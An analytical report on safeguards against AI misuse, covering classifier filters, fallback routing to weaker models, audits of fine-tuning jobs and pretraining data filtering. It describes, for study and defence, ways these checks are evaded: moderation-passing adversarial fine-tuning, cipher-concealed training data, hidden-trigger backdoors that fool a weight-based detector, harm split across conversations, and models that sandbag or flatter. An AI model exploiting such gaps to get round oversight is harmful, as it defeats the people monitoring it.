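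Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But the older design refused only 0.073% in their table, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture. The 0.05% also isn't a false positive rate, because some of the people whose requests the system flagged may have wanted help with a weapon. Anthropic measured the 0.05% in December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial that recorded what the filter would have refused.

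The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The 2025 system needed roughly 24% of the compute used to run the model. If the older design needed about the same, the new one needs less than 1%, which is little enough for a provider to check every exchange.

### Handing requests to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that passes some requests to a less capable model instead of simply refusing them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model) went to Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of organisations could use the same underlying model, with some of these safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5.

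Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small classifiers that look for requests to perform a restricted task and for harmful output. When one of them fires, Opus 5 takes over. Opus 5 can answer an ordinary question about cells but can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could. Because misuse of biology could be catastrophic, Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would wrongly flag some questions.

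A fallback model makes it sensible to flag more. Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, stopping a harmless request costs $c$, and letting a harmful one through costs $m$. Flagging is worthwhile when $pm > (1-p)c$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, the provider should flag any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If flagged requests instead get a decent answer from a weaker model, and this makes a wrongful flag only a quarter as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.025%. This assumes that the weaker model gives malicious users no useful help, which becomes harder to guarantee as fallback models improve. Opus 5, which serves as a fallback, therefore has its own safeguards.

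Users notice the mistakes because they see a message when the weaker model is answering. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 says the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Even then, the filter may fire again because the original request is still part of the conversation. One false positive can therefore affect a whole afternoon's work, which a refusal rate per request doesn't measure. Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that when Fable 5 returned to general availability in July 2026, it had an additional classifier that might produce more false positives.

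### OpenAI's moderation service

Many companies that build on a provider's model also run their own filter. OpenAI's Moderation API is free. Some customers used it to clean their training files, and the insurer could also use it to check letters before sending them. The service returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and illicit advice. It doesn't block anything, so the insurer has to decide whether to withhold a flagged letter, send it to an employee or ignore the flag.

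OpenAI warns developers not to block text automatically whenever it is flagged, because a refusal that mentions the harmful request can be flagged too. Developers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them when OpenAI updates the model behind the service.

A developer can request the scores along with the model's response, but they arrive only after the model has finished writing. If the insurer's website displays text as the model produces it, the customer will have read the letter before the insurer sees the score. Anthropic's token-by-token classifiers avoid this problem. The moderation step can also fail and return an error, and a poorly written program might treat the missing score as a pass.

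OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the moderation model's accuracy by category as an AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against detection rate as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one has a score equal to the share of harmful cases in the test set. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Some of this variation may only reflect differences in how common each category was in the test data. The tests date from September 2024, so they don't show how well the service handles what people ask today's models.

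### Precision on live traffic

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, including images made with AI. It offers the classifier free to vetted organisations, which can use it on images that people upload or generate. Providers can recognise known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, but new images have no fingerprint on file, so providers need a classifier to detect them.

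OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, a document describing how the classifier was built and tested. The card includes a section on precision in live use. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a prepared test set. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release.

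The rarity of harmful images is probably enough to produce such a difference. If a share $\pi$ of all images is harmful, a classifier with detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$ has a precision of

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A hypothetical classifier that detects 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set where half the images are harmful. On a service where one image in 10,000 is harmful, the same classifier's precision would be about 8%, so about 11 of every 12 flags would be wrong.

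OpenAI estimated, from images that users had uploaded, that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports these results and adds that the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The two figures agree, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Human reviewers would have about half as many images to look at, which matters a great deal because the material is so distressing.

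Companies that tried the classifier early got varied results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies counted different things and have different users. Anyone who adopts the classifier should measure its precision on their own traffic before deciding how many reviewers to hire or which flags should lead to automatic action.

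The card also breaks down the detection rate by group. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was also weaker for the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. An overall detection rate would have hidden these failures. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing the gap and note that other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs are better.

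### What the filters miss

Testers still get past even the best of these filters, though it now takes them much more effort. Other failures require no skill from the user.

A filter that scores each conversation separately can't detect harm that develops across several. An exchange classifier helps within one conversation because it uses the earlier messages as context. But if someone asks one ordinary question on Monday and another on Thursday, and only the combination is dangerous, each conversation gets a low score and the filter passes both. This resembles the problem with the training file whose examples are individually harmless. A provider that keeps the traffic can look for patterns across conversations later, as OpenAI does when it reviews conversations for signs of biological misuse.

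The right answer can also depend on who is asking. A hospital's security team and a thief may type the same question about a flaw in the hospital's software. If the words are identical, even a better classifier can't separate them, so any threshold either blocks both or allows both. Anthropic deals with this outside the classifier by letting people who do defensive security work apply for verification. That helps established professionals more than students or hobbyists, who may find it harder to prove what they are doing.

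Filters also miss harm that nobody built them to find. Suppose the insurer's model writes a letter that gives claimants the wrong deadline for an appeal. Some of them lose money they were owed, but the letter gets a low score in all 13 of OpenAI's categories because it contains no threats, hate or instructions for a crime. The bad medical and financial advice that earlier experiments used as training data would often pass too. Anthropic's figures of 95% and above are for weapons and don't measure how well a similar filter would catch fraud or bad advice.

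Some newer classifiers, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy each time they run, so a company can add a category without training a new model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. The insurer would also still have to think of wrong deadlines before it could write a rule about them, and would have to give the classifier the right dates to compare.

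A score of zero can also mean that the filter didn't check the input for that category. OpenAI's moderation model doesn't process audio, and it covers harassment, hate and illicit advice only in text. If the insurer submits a hateful image with no text, the hate score is 0, the same as for a photograph of a dented car.

And none of these filters runs on a downloaded model, tuned or not, unless its user chooses to install one.

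### Filters on fine-tuned models

Cunningham and colleagues tested their filters on standard Claude models, so their results don't directly show how well the filters would work after a customer fine-tunes a model. A separate classifier reads only text, so in principle it doesn't matter which model wrote it. In practice, a filter's performance may still depend on the source of the output. OpenAI's image check caught 87.3% of the bad images from one image mode and 76.9% from the other, even though the rules were the same.

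When a model refuses less often, more harm gets through even if the filter's detection rate stays the same. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful responses and the original model complies with 1% of harmful requests. Out of 10,000 such requests, five produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 30%, which is within the range found in earlier experiments, the number rises to 150. The standard model's own refusals prevent much of the harm in a guarded system, and fine-tuning can remove them without changing the filter.

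Emergent misalignment is harder to moderate. When a model recommends violence in reply to an innocent question, the prompt classifier has nothing to flag. Only the response classifier can detect the bad answer, and only if it falls into one of the classifier's categories.

A probe has another weakness, because it depends on the activations of the model it guards, which fine-tuning changes. A threshold that sent 5.5% of Sonnet 4.5's traffic to the second classifier might send far more or far less of a tuned model's. However, Guo and colleagues found that tuned models still detected harmful requests internally after they had stopped refusing them, and a probe may be able to use that signal. The provider could easily check this before release, alongside the tuned-model test, by running the tuned model on a fixed set of labelled exchanges and comparing the probe's detection and false positive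 rates with those for the original model. If the rates had worsened, the provider could retrain the probe, which is only a list of weights and takes very little compute compared with the fine-tuning.

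## Which check catches more when both are tried on the same cases?

In the most direct comparison so far, an auditor that read the training data caught slightly more harmful fine-tuning jobs than a standard test of the tuned models did. An auditor that could do both, and adapt the test to what it had read, caught more than twice as many as either. The comparison didn't include live output moderation, and no published study appears to compare that with data screening on the same fine-tuning jobs.

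### One auditor with nine sets of tools

Egler and colleagues collected 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Five came from benign training jobs and eight from adversarial ones, whose examples pass content moderation but produce a model that gives harmful answers. The team trained all 13 through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI's checks had not stopped any of them.

Moderating the training examples was a misleading way to tell adversarial jobs from benign ones. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged nothing in most of the adversarial files, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset used in one of the benign jobs. A provider that ranked the files by their share of flagged examples would have put this benign file above most of the adversarial ones.

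The auditor, which gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10, was Claude Sonnet 4. Depending on the set of tools, it could:

- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model
- send the same prompt to the original and tuned models and compare their answers
- run a standard harm test of 330 prompts, or a version that it could adapt
- write and run Python code

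The team ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, so every row below rests on 160 audits of adversarial jobs and 100 of benign ones. The middle columns give the detection rate at three false positive rates:

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harm test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Reading the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
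| Reading and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Reading, questioning, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Reading, questioning, adaptable test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Reading, questioning, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Reading, questioning, adaptable test, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

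At a 1% false positive rate, reading the data beat the standard test by only six audits out of 160. The gap was wider at 5%, and reading also had the higher AUROC. The auditor found signs of trouble in files where a content filter found none because it could consider what the examples would teach a model, whereas a filter only checks whether each example is harmful.

### How the data tells the auditor what to test

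Several of the adversarial models misbehaved only on prompts that resembled their training data, so the standard test mostly missed them. In one audit, a tuned model gave harmful answers to 0.67% of the standard prompts. After the auditor read the training file and adapted the prompts to match it, the rate rose to 31.3%.

An auditor with access to both the data and the models can read a few examples, guess what they would train a model to do, and write prompts to test the guess. If the original model refuses and the tuned one complies, the auditor has direct evidence that the training did harm. If both refuse, it can return to the data and make another guess. Without the data, it has to find the right prompt by luck, which explains why questioning the models alone was barely better than chance.

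The training file is therefore the best available evidence for choosing prompts to test a tuned model. OpenAI and Microsoft both hold the file and the finished model, yet their documentation describes the data check and the model test as separate steps. Either company could use what it finds in the file to write part of the test. This would also be cheap, since an audit limited to reading and questioning took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average.

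### Why more tools did not always help

When the auditor could question the models as well as read the data, its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 23.1% to 20.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.788. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong auditor can get even a benign model to give a harmful answer. The auditor then gives that model a high risk score, and the provider has to raise the threshold to avoid rejecting it.

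Some of those high scores were justified. The model tuned on Alpaca had lost some of its safeguards, and one tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse, though its answers were of little use. The team labelled these jobs benign because nobody intended harm, so the auditor's flags counted as false positives even when it had found real damage. A provider that wants to stop unsafe models regardless of the customer's intentions would count some of these flags as correct.

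Individual audits also varied a lot. To reduce this variation, the team had the auditor read the reports of ten earlier audits, then investigate further before giving a final score. Using only reading and questioning, this approach caught 49.4% of the adversarial jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. Eleven audits at $1 each would cost less than a tenth as much as the average training run.

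Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found a similar problem with extra tools. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden bad habits, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the habit in 35.5% of its runs when it could only chat with the model. The rate fell to 30.9% when the agent could also read summaries of 50 suspicious conversations that another auditing program had picked out.

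The summaries did help the agent recognise some habits. It recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it recognised a habit concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, perhaps because the summaries drew its attention elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes used a good tool too little, couldn't separate its useful results from the noise, or saw the right evidence without drawing the right conclusion. A tool that steered the model's activations towards honesty reduced the success rate the most, to 22.3%.

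### How much rests on five benign models

The 56.2% detection rate depends on accepting one false alarm. With all the tools, a threshold of 9 gave a false positive rate of 1%, so one of the 100 benign audits scored 9 or more. To avoid that false alarm, the provider would have to raise the threshold to 10. The detection rate would then fall to 6.2%, so half of all the adversarial audits evidently scored exactly 9.

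The same fragility explains an odd jump in the table. Detection at 1% rose from 4.2% to 56.2% when Python was added to the other tools, but the AUROC stayed at 0.811 and detection at 5% rose by less than a percentage point, so Python can't have been that valuable. More likely, a few benign audits happened to score a point lower in one set of runs than in the other.

At a 5% false positive rate, every set that combined reading with one of the harm tests caught 57.6% to 60.1%, compared with 43.1% for reading alone and 29.4% for the standard test. This is better evidence that the combination works than the jump to 56.2%. The set with reading, questioning and the adaptable test had the highest AUROC and did nearly as well at a 0% false positive rate as at 1%. A cautious provider might prefer this steadier set to the full set, even though the full set did best at 1%.

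The team also picked the thresholds from the same audits it was scoring, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new jobs. The 100 benign audits cover only five jobs, so they are much less informative than audits of 100 different benign jobs would be. If the auditor would wrongly flag 45% of all benign jobs, a random sample of five would still contain none of those about one time in twenty, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Five jobs therefore can't establish that the false positive rate for real customers is close to 1%.

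The true rate could also be lower than 1%, because the benign jobs included some deliberately difficult ones, such as insecure code for teaching, and most customers' files are probably easier to clear. But the auditor was sometimes wrong. It gave high risk scores to a model tuned on a protein dataset because it misclassified the data as containing false medical information.

The adversarial jobs were also unusual because Egler and colleagues chose ones that pass moderation. If the collection had included openly harmful files, an ordinary filter would have caught many of them, and reading the data would have caught a larger share of the jobs too. The 56.2% is an estimate of what an auditor can catch among the jobs that basic screening has missed. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably investigate better.

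### When harmful jobs are rare

Suppose a fine-tuning service receives 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are harmful. An auditor with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1% produces:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | about 6 | about 4 | 10 |
| Benign | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

About one flag in 19 is correct. If the provider rejected every flagged job, it would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop six harmful projects. Reading the data alone would produce the same number of false alarms but catch only two or three harmful projects.

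For half of its flags to be correct, the auditor could flag only about six benign jobs in 9,990, a false positive rate of 0.06%. To measure a rate that low, researchers would need thousands of benign jobs, which the providers already have.

Instead of rejecting the 106 flagged jobs, the provider could send them to a person or delay them while it runs further tests. At $1 per audit, checking all 10,000 jobs would cost about $10,000, or roughly $1,800 for each harmful job found, plus the cost of reviewing the flags. The full set of tools would cost more. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on what the six models would have been used for.

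Repeating the audit on the flagged jobs would remove false alarms that came from chance, but not those that came from a mistaken belief. If the second round had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about three harmful jobs and one benign one would still be flagged. But the auditor would probably misjudge the protein dataset again for the same reason as before.

### When two checks add up

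Suppose a service runs two checks and stops a job if either one flags it. The first misses 40% of harmful jobs and the second misses 10%. If the misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of the jobs that got past the first, so the pair misses

$$0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$$

or 4%. But if every job that the second check misses is also one that the first misses, the pair still misses 10%, and the first check has added nothing. At the other extreme, the two might never miss the same job, and the pair would catch everything.

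Write $a$ and $b$ for the two miss rates and $r$ for the correlation between the misses. The pair misses

$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

of the harmful jobs. With miss rates of 40% and 10%, the square root is about 0.147, so a correlation of 0.41 is enough to bring the total up to 10%. Two checks can thus look only moderately related and still make one of them redundant.

Using both checks also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of benign jobs, and they flag different ones, the provider in the last example would have about 200 false alarms instead of 100. The provider could reduce false alarms by stopping a job only when both checks flag it, but it would then miss any harmful job that either check missed.

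In the audit, at a 1% false positive rate, reading the data caught 23.1% of the adversarial jobs and the standard test caught 19.4%. Together the two could catch at most 42.5%, and only if they never caught the same job. The auditor with all the tools caught 56.2%, so the extra detection had to come from using the tools together, as when the auditor read the file and adapted the test. At a 5% false positive rate, the two checks would together catch 59.8% if they were independent, almost the same as the auditor's 60.1%. The evidence for an extra benefit from combining the tools therefore comes from the low false positive rates, where the figures are least reliable.

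Checks are more likely to miss the same cases if they rely on similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and so did some pairs with no publicly known connection. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. Giving the same wrong answer is slightly different from failing on the same questions, but both probably happen because the models have learned similar things.

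A provider that uses one classifier for both the training file and the live responses should expect less from the second check than its detection rate suggests. Using different models for the two checks would help, as would checking different things. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, showed that some harmful jobs can get past checks that examine each item separately, both in the training data and in live use.

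### A data filter against an output filter

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two checks comes from research on pretraining. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a small model on web text, filtering out toxic documents at three levels of strictness. They also built an output filter that sampled up to four continuations of a prompt from the model and returned the first that a classifier rated as clean, or the least toxic if none was clean.

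The team gave each model 25 tries at continuing a toxic prompt. This is the chance that at least one continuation was toxic:

| Training data | No output filter | With output filter |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 87% | 31% |
| Mild filter (85% kept) | 63% | 16% |
| Medium filter (57% kept) | 56% | 13% |
| Strict filter (22% kept) | 41% | 8% |

The output filter alone did better than the strictest data filter, which had removed more than three-quarters of the documents. It did better even though the comparison favored the data filter, because the researchers judged toxicity with the same classifier they had used to filter the data, while the output filter used a different one.

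The two filters appear to miss things roughly independently of each other. The percentages refer to 25 tries, so they have to be converted to rates per continuation before they can be multiplied. If every continuation has the same independent chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is $1-(1-p)^{25}$. Solving for $p$ gives 7.8% with no filter, 2.1% with the strict data filter, 1.5% with the output filter and 0.33% with both. The data filter alone cut the rate to about 27% of its original level, and the output filter alone cut it to about 19%. Independent filters would together have cut it to 0.39%, close to the 0.33% for both. The mild and medium filters fit the same pattern.

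This calculation is rough because prompts differ in how much toxicity they provoke, but it suggests that a data filter and an output filter can together reduce toxicity almost as much as they would if their effects were independent. OpenAI's two image checks, which also cover different things, were fairly close to independent.

This may not hold for a fine-tuning service. The model had 1.4 billion parameters and is now very old, and rude text is easy to recognise in both the training data and the responses. A provider's hardest cases are jobs whose training data looks clean, and an output filter has an advantage there only if the responses look harmful.

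An ordinary filter may miss harmful exchanges with a tuned model whose training data concealed its purpose. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes monitors for such models. OpenAI's moderation model was right almost 0% of the time on harmful requests to them. A leading language model was right 46% to 100% of the time, depending on how the data had concealed its purpose, but only after the researchers had told it what to look for. A probe that read the tuned model's activations was right 97% to 100% of the time.

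The probe also had an advantage, because the researchers had trained it partly on activations from similar models. A version trained only on ordinary text was much weaker. A provider that monitors models during use can catch training jobs that content moderation of the training file would miss, provided the monitor is better than a standard content filter.

### Audits that do not read the training data

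An auditor can sometimes find out what a model has learned without seeing its training file. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each tuned to have a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional parameters, across all of these versions to make each one describe its habit when asked. They hoped the adapter would also work on models with habits that nobody had listed.

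The adapter had some success when the team tested it on nine models that complied with harmful requests in a hidden way. A program condensed the models' answers into five guesses about each model's behaviour, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of the runs. The adapter succeeded at least once with seven of the nine models.

That 57.8% came from an easier test than the auditing agent's 56.2%. The researchers knew that all nine models had a hidden behaviour and allowed five guesses, while the agent also had to clear benign models. A provider would need to know how often the adapter makes an honest customer's model report something it doesn't do. Another experiment by Shenoy and colleagues gives some idea of this. Two models that deliberately performed below their ability described such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% of answers from models that didn't underperform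 deliberately.

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (October 2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues examine how fine-tuning has changed a model's parameters, without running the tuned model. The change is $\Delta W = W_D - W_0$, where $W_0$ is the parameters before training and $W_D$ is the parameters after training on a dataset $D$. The auditor first makes reference models by tuning copies of the same original model on data of a known type. Some copies learn to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks such as maths.

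Let $\mu_C$ be the average change in the reference models that learned to comply. Let $\mu_N$ be the average for the harmless ones, with equal weight on refusals and ordinary tasks. The method looks for the amounts of each, $c$ and $n$, that together come closest to the change in the customer's model:

$$\min_{c \ge 0,\; n \ge 0} \; \lVert \Delta W - (c\,\mu_C + n\,\mu_N) \rVert^2$$

The risk score is the harmful share of this mixture, $c/(c+n)$. If the closest match has $c = 0.3$ and $n = 0.9$, the score is 0.25. Files with a larger share of harmful examples reliably produce higher scores, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that 25% of the examples were harmful.

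The researchers tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Data from the same sources as the references | 0.911 |
| Same harmful prompts, with compliance or refusal as the answer | 0.988 |
| Harmful data from a different public dataset | 1.000 |
| Newly written data | 0.9998 |
| Models with a hidden trigger | 0.232 |
| Hidden trigger, with 24 extra reference models | 0.721 |

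The result for matching prompts shows that the method was detecting how the model had learned to respond to harmful requests, because the two files in each pair contained the same requests and differed only in the answers. A filter that reads only the prompts would have treated both files alike.

The method did better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, probably because the tests on unfamiliar data included no files with less than 5% harmful examples. Files with a smaller share of harmful examples are harder to detect. When Bao and colleagues varied the share, the AUROC was 0.718 at 1%, 0.843 at 2% and 0.995 at 5%.

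An auditor would need 12 to 24 small training runs to make the references for each original model, since four to eight reference models of each type were enough to come close to the full results. A fine-tuning service could easily do this, since it has the original parameters and controls the training. The method also worked on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and on files of 10,000 examples. Bao and colleagues didn't test it on models tuned by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

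Most of the harmful training data in these tests was openly harmful, so an auditor that could read it would often have caught it easily too. The method is more valuable when the training data is unavailable, for example when checking an open-weight model that a stranger has tuned. The auditor would still need a trusted copy of the original model.

The method did worse on models with a hidden trigger, which behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.232, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it usually rated these models as safer than clean ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.768, but the auditor would have to know in advance that the model had a trigger, and the reversal would ruin the results on every other kind of harm. Adding eight reference models with the same trigger raised the AUROC to only about 0.35, and adding 24 raised it to 0.721. The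 method works well for changes that resemble its references, so an auditor has to anticipate a type of harm to detect it this way.

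## What does filtering pretraining data prevent that output moderation cannot?

A model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain it to anyone, even if no filter checks its answers. Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep that knowledge out of the model. Unlike output moderation, this protection remains when someone copies the parameters and runs them elsewhere.

Filtering pretraining data could also help a fine-tuning service. If a customer's training data weakens a model's refusals, the damage is smaller when the model has no dangerous abilities.

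### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either ordinary data or data with text related to biological threats removed. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions covering biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

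The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for 6,178 blocklisted terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. This step takes very little compute and clears about 92% of the documents. A small classifier then scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. The full pipeline added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

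The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%.

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, when random guessing would get 25%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, the model didn't see the options, and the researchers checked which of the four it considered most probable. The last column is an average over four tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

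| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance. General ability hardly changed. The gap between the two filters on the multiple-choice test may be random variation, because a score of 35% on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

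### What the protection withstood

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on biology papers like those the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal state. At first it suppressed the model's biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, but training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is encouraging for fine-tuning services, because harmless customer files can weaken refusals but are unlikely to teach a model virology.

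A run of 10,000 steps is short in absolute terms, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they think the real obstacle is good training data. They note that WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. Nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be, so filtering might add only a few dollars to the cost of an attack, or a great deal more.

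It is also uncertain how much of the resistance comes from the missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that two models with the same behaviour and training data can relearn at different speeds because their parameters are arranged differently.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information that someone gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool might find such a passage by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could find it too, so the model may add little. Their argument seems right for a single fact but less so for a task that requires finding and combining many papers.

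Adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped them resist answering the questions even when they were given the abstract. The two safeguards together also worked better against several other kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This didn't reliably help, and in several tests it raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

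### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. Filtering reduced accuracy on dangerous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model had gained over guessing:

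$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% on the multiple-choice test and the weak filter removed 50%. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ. Both experiments left much of the multiple-choice performance intact, and Anthropic's model had so little to begin with that a third of it was only three percentage points.

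The Anthropic team also found that a classifier that scores better on labelled examples doesn't always make a better filter. They compared six methods on documents written by a language model. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They used a small fine-tuned classifier instead and tried having Sonnet check what it flagged. The model trained on data filtered by both did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the documents they used to choose the classifier.

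### Knowledge in removable parameters

A filter can only remove what it recognises. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method that keeps the dangerous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. Each kind of text affects the parameters differently:

| Text | Removable parameters | All other parameters |
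|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | Learn | Frozen |
| Labelled safe | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

This method has an advantage over filtering when some text is unlabelled. Once the removable parameters start to specialise in a subject, they do most of the learning from any further text on it, even if that text is unlabelled. In one experiment, the team tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. The remaining parameters learned only about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

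The team then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but it needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training. Relearning the biology took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering, compared with only 13 million after RMU, a well-known method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

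Later work gives each dangerous subject its own module. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters and four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A biosecurity laboratory could use a version with virology while everyone else uses one without it. A developer would have to train 16 models to get the same choice by filtering.

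Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. When the researchers removed the labels from a random half of all the data, deletion worked considerably better than filtering. However, a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text rather than a random sample.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token is sent to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The developer fine-tunes the complete model, then deletes the experts on the dangerous subject just before delivery, which also removes whatever those experts learned in fine-tuning.

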